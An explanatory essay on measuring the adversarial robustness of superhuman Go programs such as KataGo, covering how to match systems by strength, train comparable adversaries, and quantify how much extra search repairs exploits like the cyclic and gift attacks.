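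Tseng and colleagues therefore paid two professionals to play the transformer. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, lost his game. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, won his first with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that the transformer misplayed. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness until the developers added positions from that opening to the training games. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in his second game and lost.

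Two wins in three games give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the true win rate. This is consistent with the estimate of 3,848, but also with a rating hundreds of points lower or higher. How strong the transformer looks also depends on whether the opponent knows about its bad opening, though that opening will hardly affect its average over ordinary games.

A large direct match gives a much firmer anchor. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested their program at an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores imply Elo leads of about 180 and 100 points, with standard errors of about 25 and 51. The program also came first when they recalculated the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games played on the public ladder over two months.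 Top Go professionals are unlikely to play hundreds of even games against a program that nearly always beats them, so Go testers will probably have to keep using indirect chains.

### Visits, arithmetic, seconds and money

A threshold in visits is easy to reproduce but doesn't account for the computation each visit takes. According to Wang and colleagues, one evaluation takes about 33 billion arithmetic operations with KataGo's 40-block network and about 17 billion with its 20-block network, so the larger network uses about twice as much arithmetic at equal visits. Based on the KataGo project's rough estimate of the rating gain from doubling speed, a network half as fast as its rival must be rated roughly 150 to 250 points higher at equal visits to be as strong when both have the same thinking time.

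The number of parameters is a poor substitute for measured compute. KataGo's 18-block networks have 26 million parameters and its 40-block networks have 47 million, yet Tseng and colleagues report that they use similar compute per evaluation. The fall from about 84 visits to 52 between the 2022 and 2023 networks therefore reduced total compute, since each visit took a similar amount.

Counting floating-point operations corrects for network size, and the count doesn't depend on the machine. It can still be inaccurate, because KataGo stores evaluations and reuses them when the search returns to the same position. Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20 to 50% of the compute estimated from the visit count. The count also doesn't reflect that chips run some kinds of arithmetic much faster than others.

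Running time depends on all of this and on the quality of the software. Tseng and colleagues ran their transformer through a general-purpose format for neural networks. KataGo's own 18-block network ran 43% slower in that format than in KataGo's native code. For most of the project they also ran the transformer at a higher numerical precision than it needed, and they estimate that the lower precision would have cut its training from 1,247 GPU-days to 563. Timing the two designs on that set-up would have made the transformer look slower for reasons unrelated to its design.

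Operators ultimately care about money, but it is the least stable unit. If the rental price of a graphics card halves, the cost of reaching the level also halves, even though the system and its games haven't changed. It makes sense to report the threshold in visits, along with the measured time per visit, so that readers can convert it using their own hardware and prices.

### Ratings that mislead

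KataGo's rating list is based on more than two million games, so random error is small for networks that have played many of them. But KataGo's site warns that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other. A new network may learn to exploit mistakes that other KataGo networks tend to make, and gain points that it would not gain against other opponents. Suppose that doubling the visits adds 200 points, and that a new network leads its predecessor by 200 points when both are rated against KataGo networks but by only 150 when they are rated against other programs. Based on the KataGo-only ratings, the new network would seem to need 50% of its predecessor's visits to reach the same level, when it actually needs 59%. It would then run with too little search in an equal-strength test, and the comparison would exaggerate any loss of robustness. Adding unrelated programs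 to the rating pool helps to correct this.

Ratings are also misleading when results aren't transitive. If A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three players the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. The KataGo project uses a variety of networks in its rating games to avoid such "rock-paper-scissors" results. A tester can look for them by comparing the model's predictions with each pair's actual score. The adversaries must stay out of the rating pool, because their wins would lower the victim's rating, and the measure of ordinary strength would then include part of the robustness result.

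Strength scales also have limits. Wang and colleagues found that on 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards, KataGo wins every game against itself when it plays black. When colour decides the result, extra search can't raise the score, so there is no compute threshold to find. On the full board, ratings of 4,500 or 5,000 come entirely from games between programs, and no person is strong enough to check them.

Extending a curve beyond the measured budgets is risky even when the measurements are good. Tseng and colleagues trained another network with the vision transformer's design on games from KataGo's stronger networks, and it was an estimated 277 points better than the original at 300 visits. If each doubling of visits added 111 points, as it did for the original, the new network would reach the level at about 6,300 visits instead of about 35,800. But the 111-point figure comes from a budget about 100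 times larger than 300 visits, and nobody knows whether the lead lasts that far. A few games at 4,096 and 8,192 visits would give a more reliable estimate than this calculation.

### What "superhuman" meant in July 2026

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo is a useful test of the human anchor because the top-ranked human played a current program. Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He won the second by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the third by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1.

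PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's two-stone handicap. 观察者网 reports that the extra stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game, with a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had a fixed 20 seconds a move.

So the match doesn't cast doubt on the claim that KataGo is stronger than any human in an even game, but it gives little evidence of how much stronger. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. The games also weren't repeats of each other, since Shin changed his tactics after losing the first and KataGo opened the third differently.

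His approach was close to ordinary good play. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that had worked for Li. 羊城晚报 explains the choice differently, saying that the long corner sequence uses up part of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and held on to his territory. Neither account mentions anything like the cyclic attack, so the match is evidence about strength more than about robustness.

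The time limit makes it hard to place KataGo on the rating scale, because the number of visits it completes in 20 seconds depends on the network and graphics card. A card that sustains ten trillion operations a second could evaluate the 2022 network about 6,000 times in 20 seconds. That network's estimated rating at 4,096 visits is 5,124. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the best human would win about one in 1,300 even games against it. Shin's two wins don't contradict this, because they were handicap games and the formula doesn't account for handicap stones. But if two stones can make up for a gap of well over 1,000 points, either the stones are a very large advantage at this level or the gap is smaller against people than against other KataGo networks.

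A tester could learn more by having KataGo play itself with the same handicap. The stronger copy would use the match settings and give two stones to a copy with less search. The tester would look for the number of visits at which the weaker copy wins about half the games, which would give a rough value for two stones on KataGo's own scale. If professionals also win about half their two-stone games against KataGo at the match settings, they are roughly as strong as the weaker copy, at least in this kind of game. Three games are far too few to estimate the professionals' win rate, but their earlier two-stone games against KataGo could be added. 观察者网 cites a Korean newspaper's judgement that KataGo won those games overwhelmingly.

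## Making the attack equally hard for every system

After finding a threshold for each system, the tester attacks both. The equal-strength comparison assumes that the two adversaries are equally well trained, which is probably its hardest assumption to satisfy. An adversary that trained too little, or against the wrong victim, wins fewer games, which makes the system it attacks look more robust than it is.

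### Why an old adversary can't judge a new system

The test that needs the least compute reuses an adversary that beat the old system. This *fixed adversary* needs no further training, and other testers can run exactly the same one. But this test tends to favour the new system, because the adversary learned to exploit its training opponent's mistakes, and the new network makes somewhat different ones. A *fresh adversary* is trained against the system under test, which can take hundreds of days of graphics-card time.

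An adversary can become specialised to the network it trains against. When Wang and colleagues continued training their cyclic adversary against a later KataGo network, its win rate against its original target, the unchanged 2022 network, fell from 97% to 56%.

The original adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Both programs are still vulnerable to its strategy. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero by hand, even when Leela Zero used 100,000 visits a move, and other players have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo. The adversary did badly at least partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, so its low win rates are not good evidence that either program is far more robust than KataGo.

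Researchers still use old attacks to judge new designs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones. On 24 games that the cyclic adversary had already played, the new design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is decent evidence that the network evaluates those positions better, but it doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

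An old adversary is therefore useful mainly when it wins, since a loss rules out only that one attack.

### KataGo's defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer began training against the cyclic attack in mid-December 2022. He hand-picked positions from the adversary's games, added variations in which the same group had more or fewer liberties, and started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. The original adversary had won every game against the 2022 network when that network played without search. By May 2023, it won 5.9% of 2,000 games against the latest 60-block network without search, and none of 50 when that network used 32 visits.

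Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics card running for a day). Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The attack was still cyclic, but with the ring in a different part of the board. The researchers stopped because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising. They guessed from the curve that passing 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days. So the defence had increased the compute the attack needed, but it hadn't removed the weakness.

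KataGo kept training on such positions, and their share of the games grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of December 2023 with two adversaries. The "continuous" adversary, which trained against a series of KataGo releases up to that month, used another cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The "gift" adversary used a new attack and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo would then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that should have been dead survives. The attack works even though KataGo trains under this rule and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids.

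Testing with a fixed adversary is also misleading for the gift attack. The gift adversary never won a game against the 2022 network, even at four visits, but KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too.

In February 2024 he added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network appears to resist both attacks almost completely. The continuous adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, over 200 games.

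Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2023. After 293 more GPU-days of training, this "big" adversary, which builds a larger ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

| KataGo network | Cyclic adversary | Trained to beat this network? | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
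| June 2022 | Original | Yes | 97% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | Yes | 47% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | Yes | 65% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | No | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | Yes | 75% |

The rise from 65% to 75% also doesn't show that KataGo became less robust between December and May. At 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35% of games against the December network, while the continuous adversary won 27%, even though it alone had trained to beat that network. The continuous adversary's win rate therefore understated how weak the December network was. It did worse despite using 1,098 GPU-days of fine-tuning, nearly four times as many as the big adversary. Tseng and colleagues guess that it happened to learn a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

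Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand fit this explanation. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that he failed more than 20 times with the continuous adversary's method before beating the December network at 512 visits. With the big adversary's method, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

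KataGo's developer had responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up with *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between training a victim and training an adversary. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim first trained on a mix of ordinary self-play and games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, until its win rate levelled off. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim. Games from all earlier rounds stayed in the victim's training data, which probably helped it keep its earlier defences.

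| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most victim visits during attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while attack took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Each victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary, winning over 95% of its games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it could typically beat all the earlier adversaries too.

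The ninth victim won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary. The ninth adversary, which trained against that victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. As with KataGo's own training, the fixed adversary suggested that the defence had nearly solved the problem and the fresh one showed that it hadn't. (The ninth victim is the attack-resistant network whose rating was slightly below the original's.)

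All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A human who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the victims had to learn each variation more or less separately.

### How a failed attack can pass for a robust victim

The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly whenever their victims used 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat all of the victims, including those three, even when they used 4,096 visits. A tester who saw only round 8 might wrongly conclude that eight rounds of training had produced a robust Go program.

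Tseng and colleagues think that the three adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little, but they can't rule out that these victims really did take longer to break. The adversary also got different amounts of training in these rounds. The researchers stopped round 5 because progress was slow, and from round 6 they aimed for about 250 million training steps because they no longer expected to reach high visit counts.

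Three separate attacks on the ninth victim show how much the path of training matters:

- The "atari" adversary started from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.
- The "stalling" adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.
- The ninth iterated adversary started from its eight predecessors' training and won 59% at 4,096.

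All three are fresh adversaries, and none trained against more than 512 victim visits. Yet at 4,096 visits, a tester could report that the victim loses 4% of attacked games or 59%, depending on which adversary they used. Compute explains some of this difference, since total training compute was 1,401, 2,434 and 7,337 GPU-days, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The big adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning to find an attack that works at high visits, and the stalling adversary levelled off after 211. Both had started from finished cyclic adversaries.

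A flat training curve doesn't prove that the victim is robust either. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visits. If its training had ended during the flat stretch, the victim would have looked more robust than it was.

The safeguard that takes the least compute is to play the best adversaries trained against other systems against any victim that seems robust. This requires running games but no further training. Playing the ninth adversary against the earlier victims revealed their weaknesses. But this method works only if someone has already found a good attack on a similar system.

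### Measuring robustness by the cost of the attack

Since more training usually makes an adversary better, it makes sense to ask how much training an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues define *training-compute robustness* this way. Take a victim π that uses a fixed inference compute *I* per move. Its *p*-level training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games, while itself using no more than *I* per move:

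$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \{\, \text{compute}(T) \;:\; \text{the adversary from } T \text{ wins at least } 1-p \text{ against } \pi \,\}$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of possible training methods, including every choice of settings and attack algorithm. At the 25% level, for example, the adversary must win 75% of games. The limit on the adversary's inference compute stops it from winning just by searching much more than the victim. The result also depends on *I*, so the same network's robustness is different at 64 visits than at 512.

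Experiments can only give upper bounds on the minimum compute an attacker needs. If a training run uses 3,671 GPU-days to produce a good enough adversary, the minimum is at most 3,671, but a better method might have needed only 300. A failed run gives no lower bound, because the attacker could have succeeded with other settings. A copy of the victim wins half its games against the original, so even without running an attack, we know that the 50%-level robustness can't exceed the compute needed to train the victim, and that it is zero if the attacker can copy the victim's weights.

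If the best known attacks take 2,000 GPU-days against the old system and 3,000 against the new one, the true minimum could still be lower for the new one, because both figures are only upper bounds. Using the same kind of attack on both systems makes it more likely that the two bounds are loose by a similar amount, but it doesn't make either one tight.

The compute needed for an attack can be measured in GPU-days or as a fraction of the compute used to train the victim. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 10% of the 21,681 used to train its victim. The big adversary took 3,671, counting the adversaries it started from, which is 9% of the 41,511 used to train its victim, the May 2024 network. The attack therefore took 65% more GPU-days but a smaller fraction of the victim's training compute, because the victim's compute had nearly doubled. If the original 2,223 GPU-days had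 been enough against the May 2024 network too, the fraction would have fallen to 5% even though the attacker needed the same amount of compute as before.

These figures also come from different win rates, 97% and 75%. The earlier checkpoint that won 94% against the patched 2022 network had used a little over half as much compute as the final adversary, or about 6% of the victim's compute. Starting from that figure, the attack's compute goes up even relative to the victim's. A comparison should therefore fix the win rate, then measure the compute needed to reach it.

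Relative figures also depend on how compute is estimated and what is counted. The 14% that Wang and colleagues gave for the original adversary uses the same 2,223 GPU-days, but divides them by a lower estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The ninth iterated adversary took 26% as much compute as its victim, but the victim's total includes about 6,300 GPU-days used to train earlier adversaries. Without those, the figure is 33%. If only the last round of attack is counted, it is under 4%. The experimental vision transformer is an extreme case, since its adversary took 467% as much compute as the transformer itself, mainly because the transformer took so little to train.

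For an equal-strength comparison, the absolute cost of an attack is the better main measure, because an attacker pays for the same GPU-days however much the developer spent. Cost relative to the developer's spending instead shows whether attacking a system is getting easier or harder compared with building it.

### Setting up an equal attack

A simple way to compare two attacks is to give both the same budget and see how far each gets. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) did this with programs that play the video game Pong. It trained a new opponent against each program for 6 million steps and used the opponent's final score to measure robustness. The new opponent reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps against a program that had trained only on the game's built-in opponent. It scored less against programs that had trained against earlier versions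 of themselves, and least against the later of these programs.

In Go, giving attackers the same number of training games is different from giving them the same number of GPU-days. Each time the adversary makes a move with 600 visits, its search runs the victim's network about 300 times, and the victim's reply at 512 visits takes up to 512 more evaluations. If the victim uses only 64 visits, the total falls from about 812 evaluations to 364. The attacker can then play about 2.2 times as many training games in the same GPU-days, assuming that the networks take the same compute to run. The comparison should include this advantage because it is real. A tester should fix the GPU-days and also report the number of games, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from training games needing less compute.

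Both systems should be attacked from the same starting checkpoint, but that isn't always enough. An adversary that has already trained against the old system has a head start against it, which makes the new system look better than it should. The evaluation can instead start from a checkpoint that has trained against neither system, or use several checkpoints, some early and some late, and count the adversary's best result against each system. The choice also depends on the attacker. Someone with access to published adversaries won't start from nothing, so the compute they need is closer to the big adversary's 293 GPU-days than to the full 3,671.

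Training the attacker with the same settings for every system can also be unfair. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attackers that slightly distort what simulated walking robots sense. They trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and the strongest 5% of combinations overlapped very little from one defence to another. A tester who tunes an attack on the old system and reuses the settings on the new one may therefore be running a weak attack without knowing it. A fair test tunes the attack separately for each system, with the same budget for finding good settings.

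Andam and colleagues' results also show why the tester shouldn't average over attackers. On one task, a defence earned a reward of at least 4,701 against every attacker of one type, but another type reduced its reward to 1,624. An average can hide a failure like that, so they recommend reporting the worst case, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers.

Each of the 432 combinations was repeated with three random seeds, which set a program's random choices. That many runs would take too much compute in Go, but even a few help. Three of the nine iterated attacks stalled. If a third of all runs stall and miss the weakness, and the runs are independent, the chance that three runs all miss it is about 4%. Both systems need the same number of runs, because the best of five attacks will usually beat the best of two even if the victims are equally robust.

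The tester should also choose the stopping rule in advance. Tseng and colleagues stopped some runs when the victim's search began to take a lot of compute, some when progress slowed and some after a set number of steps. They extended round 7 because the win rate had started to climb just before the planned end. These decisions make sense if the goal is to find attacks on a limited budget, but they test some victims harder than others. Training every adversary for the same number of GPU-days avoids this, and publishing the whole win-rate curve lets readers see whether the adversary was still improving.

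The amount of search the victim uses during training also matters, because an adversary trained only against a victim with 512 visits may not succeed at 4,096. The continuous, big and ninth iterated adversaries succeeded, while the gift, atari and stalling adversaries mostly failed, and nobody could tell beforehand which would succeed. In an equal-strength comparison, each system's adversary should therefore finish its training against that system at the system's own threshold. It can work up to that level in steps, as the original cyclic adversary did. For a system that needs 4,096 visits, each pair of moves takes over five times as many evaluations as at 512, by the same count as before.

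Other settings need to match too. In several runs the adversary won noticeably more games in training than in evaluation, because the victim chose its moves slightly differently. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, gives a more extreme example. The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves, and a default KataGo setting prevents the victim from passing in reply and winning immediately. Turning that setting off defeats the adversary, though the researchers think they would have found a different attack if it had been off.

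All this takes a lot of compute, but it is possible. Two systems, three starting points and two seeds make twelve runs. At 293 GPU-days each, they would take about 3,500 GPU-days in total, or 8% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

### How much the adversary searches

The gift, atari and stalling adversaries used 600 visits against victims with 512, and they won far fewer games when their victims searched more. To test whether the adversaries were winning only because they searched more than their victims, Tseng and colleagues kept the victims at 512 visits and reduced the adversaries' search. With no search, the three adversaries still won 13 to 29% of their games. With 64 visits they won 55 to 91%, and the stalling adversary did as well as it had with 600. More search helped the adversaries, but they could win with far less than their victims had.

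More search doesn't necessarily make an adversary better. Wang and colleagues varied how much the original cyclic adversary searched against the patched 2022 network, which played at 4,096 visits. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits didn't help and may have hurt.

An equal-strength comparison needs this check more than most tests, because it reduces the victim's search but usually not the adversary's. Against a victim using 64 visits, an adversary using 600 runs the victim's network nearly five times as often per move as the victim does. This exceeds the limit in the definition of training-compute robustness, which would allow the adversary only about 125 visits. A tester could use 125 visits against both systems, which would satisfy the limit and, if the result for the original adversary holds more widely, weaken the attack very little.

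## How quickly extra search repairs the weakness

The gap between the equal-compute and equal-strength results depends on how fast an adversary's win rate falls as its victim searches more, and this varies widely even within Go. One adversary's win rate drops from 81% to 4% when its victim gets eight times as much search. Another still wins 72% of its games when its victim gets about 2,400 times as much.

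### A baseline from self-play

Tseng and colleagues call this property *inference-compute robustness*. It is the rate at which a victim's win rate against a given opponent rises as the victim gets more inference compute. For a set of possible opponents, they use the slowest of these rates. This makes sense because an attacker can choose the attack that search does least to stop.

One baseline for judging how quickly extra search repairs the weakness is the victim's record against a copy of itself held at a fixed search budget. If the copy always gets 512 visits, the victim wins half the games at 512 visits and more with additional search. The 2022 KataGo network gains about 208 rating points per doubling between 512 and 4,096 visits, so the copy's expected score falls from 50% to about 2.7% after three doublings of the victim's search.

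The baseline is how quickly the copy's win rate falls as search increases. Because the copy is one possible opponent, the slowest decline across all opponents can't be faster than this baseline. If an adversary's win rate falls much more slowly than the copy's, the adversary is exploiting a weakness that extra search does little to fix.

Tseng and colleagues plotted both kinds of curve, and the curves for their strongest adversaries stayed above the baseline. The victims had to add more search to beat these adversaries than to beat themselves, so none of the defended victims had strong inference-compute robustness. The defences did fairly well by this measure against the atari and gift adversaries, though.

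### Turning win rates into slopes

Percentages are awkward for comparing these curves because they can't go above 100 or below 0. *Log-odds* don't have this problem. If an adversary wins a fraction *w* of its games, its log-odds are

$$\text{logit}(w) = \ln \frac{w}{1-w}$$

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If the win rate is *w*<sub>1</sub> when the victim uses *c*<sub>1</sub> visits and *w*<sub>2</sub> when it uses *c*<sub>2</sub>, the average change per doubling is

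$$\beta = \frac{\text{logit}(w_2) - \text{logit}(w_1)}{\log_2 (c_2 / c_1)}$$

A more negative slope means that search repairs the weakness faster.

Log-odds also convert easily to and from Elo ratings, since a gap of *g* points equals log-odds of *g* × ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576*g*. At 208 points per doubling, the 2022 network's self-play baseline is therefore about −1.2.

For the original cyclic adversary, Wang and colleagues measured win rates of 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. That is 11.25 doublings, so

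$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.72/0.28) - \ln(0.973/0.027)}{11.25} = \frac{0.94 - 3.58}{11.25} \approx -0.23$$

The atari adversary won 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096, three doublings later:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.04/0.96) - \ln(0.81/0.19)}{3} = \frac{-3.18 - 1.45}{3} \approx -1.54$$

Each doubling of search therefore cuts the original adversary's odds of winning by about 21%, and the atari adversary's by about 79%. The same calculation for the other adversaries gives:

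| Adversary | Victim | Win rate at the lower budget | Win rate at the higher budget | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Ninth iterated victim | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | −1.75 |
| Atari | Ninth iterated victim | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | −1.54 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | −0.40 |
| Original cyclic | KataGo, June 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | −0.23 |
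| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | −0.21 |
| Ninth iterated | Ninth iterated victim | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | −0.17 |

The adversaries fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. The stalling and atari slopes are steeper than the baseline of −1.2, so extra search beats these adversaries faster than it beats a weaker copy of the victim. (That baseline comes from the 2022 network, but the ninth victim started from it and is only slightly weaker, so its own is probably similar.)

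The other four slopes are much shallower. This could be partly because they cover higher budgets, where extra search may add less strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that an early KataGo network gained about 148 points per doubling, which would give a baseline of about −0.85. That is still at least twice as steep as any of the four. Nobody has a reliable rating for KataGo at 10 million visits, so the baseline for the far end of the original adversary's range is unknown.

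The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval alone allows slopes from −0.17 to −0.29. KataGo also used 1,024 search threads in those games, which weakens its play at a given number of visits. A single thread might have given a somewhat steeper slope, but it would have been far too slow. Even on high-end consumer hardware, 10 million visits take over an hour per move.

### What the slope does to a comparison

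Suppose an adversary beats the old system in 40% of games and the new one in 20% when both systems have the same search budget. The new system reaches the old one's strength with a quarter of the search, which is two halvings. If the slope is −1.5, two halvings add 3.0 to the adversary's log-odds of beating the new system, which raises its win rate from 20% to 83%. If the slope is −0.2, they add 0.4, and the win rate rises from 20% to 27%.

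At equal strength, the new system is 43 points worse than the old one with the steep slope and 13 points better with the shallow one, even though the equal-compute result is the same in both cases. The new system breaks even with the old one when a user cuts the search by about 36% in the first case and about 97% in the second.

The steep slope also matters for savings smaller than fourfold. KataGo's estimated threshold for matching the human record fell from 84 visits in 2022 to 52 in 2023, which is 0.7 halvings. In the same example, a saving of that size would raise the adversary's win rate from 20% to 41% with the steep slope, which cancels the whole gain, but only to 22% with the shallow slope.

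A lower threshold brings back the weaknesses that a few doublings of search had fixed, but hardly affects those that barely respond to search. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Board* that the continuous adversary keeps winning when KataGo uses orders of magnitude more search than it needs to be superhuman. At 65,536 visits, KataGo uses about a thousand times the search it needs to be superhuman.

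### Why search fixes some attacks and not others

The gift attack seems to belong with the steep group, since its win rate falls very sharply after 1,024 visits. According to KataGo's developer, this is because the attack relies on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search can find the refutation much more easily than in a cyclic position.

He also found that the network's raw predictions for these positions don't change with the version of the repetition rule, even though the rule decides who wins. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless.

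Tseng and colleagues add that the gift attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to favor the losing move, but not enough to find what follows it. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand when KataGo used one visit. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, he could still set up the position at 256 and 512 visits, but KataGo didn't play the losing move.

In a cyclic attack, KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so the adversary can set up a capture that takes deeper search to find. To test how much search KataGo needs to see the danger, Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

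Those games were against an older version of the adversary, which had trained against a victim using at most 256 visits. The final version, which had trained against far more search, set deeper traps. In 25 games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in 25 of the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

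The difference between gift and cyclic attacks doesn't fully explain how much search helps. The atari, stalling and ninth iterated adversaries all use cyclic attacks against the same victim, yet two of their slopes are steep and one is nearly flat. The depth of the trap may matter more. In the atari adversary's example game, the victim makes its fatal mistake just one move before it loses the whole group. It could have saved the group by capturing one of several exposed stones, and search should find that capture fairly quickly.

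The overall measure takes the slowest rate across the adversaries tested, so including the ninth iterated adversary changes the ninth victim's estimated slope from −1.54 to −0.17. An adversary that nobody has trained yet could make the slope even shallower.

### Where a single slope misleads

Each slope in the table comes from two points, and the curve may not be straight between or beyond them. The continuous adversary also won 91% of games at 512 visits, so its curve flattens, with a slope of −0.56 from 512 to 4,096 visits and −0.40 from 4,096 to 65,536. The atari adversary's curve probably gets steeper, because it still wins a few games at 4,096 visits but none at 8,192.

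The passing adversary is a more extreme case. It trained only against KataGo without search, and *Adversarial policies in Go* puts the limit of what it can exploit at about 8 visits. Wang and colleagues found that it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits and 8% at 16, a slope of −4.4 over one doubling. A tester who measured at 16 and 32 visits would miss nearly all of that drop, so testers should measure the slope between the two budgets in the comparison. The slopes in the table come from 512 visits and up, so they are only a rough guide near KataGo's superhuman threshold, as in the example with 84 and 52 visits.

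Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an adversary wins none or all of 200 games, its log-odds are minus or plus infinity. A fall from 99.9% to 99% changes the log-odds as much as a fall from 50% to 9%, though it would make almost no difference to a user. Sampling error also grows near the extremes. If the atari adversary's 4% came from 100 games, the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 10%, and the slope could be anywhere from −1.2 to −2.0. It is better to measure at budgets where the adversary wins between 10% and 90% of its games, and to report the raw counts with the slope.

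Even a well-measured slope depends on the adversary as well as the victim. The ninth iterated adversary's slope is −0.17 against the ninth victim. Against the December 2023 KataGo network, which it never trained against, it wins 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That is a slope of −0.31, although over a lower range of budgets.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why a falling win rate may exaggerate how much search improves the victim's judgement:

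- The adversary's search usually assumes that the victim doesn't search, and this assumption gets worse as the victim searches more.
- A victim with much more search may play differently from the one the adversary trained against.
- The victim may simply create fewer cyclic groups, without understanding them any better.

How the adversary models its victim's search can have a large effect on its win rate. When Wang and colleagues made an older version of the cyclic adversary simulate that search exactly, it won every game in the test. When it used the assumption that takes less compute, its win rate fell as the victim searched more. An attacker with enough compute for the exact simulation might therefore see its win rate fall much less than the published curve shows. The ten-position test avoids this problem because KataGo chooses a move in a fixed position, and the test's results suggest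 that search improves KataGo's judgement.

The slopes may also be out of date. The newest network in the table is from May 2024. KataGo announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026, before the transformers in July, and their slopes could be quite different.

A steep slope does not protect someone who runs the system with little search. A developer who tests the ninth victim at 4,096 visits could correctly report that search fixes the atari attack. But anyone running the same victim at 512 visits, still eight times KataGo's superhuman threshold, would lose most of the attacked games. At four visits, all the victims that Tseng and colleagues tested were still vulnerable, including those with defences.

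## Comparing systems at the matched level

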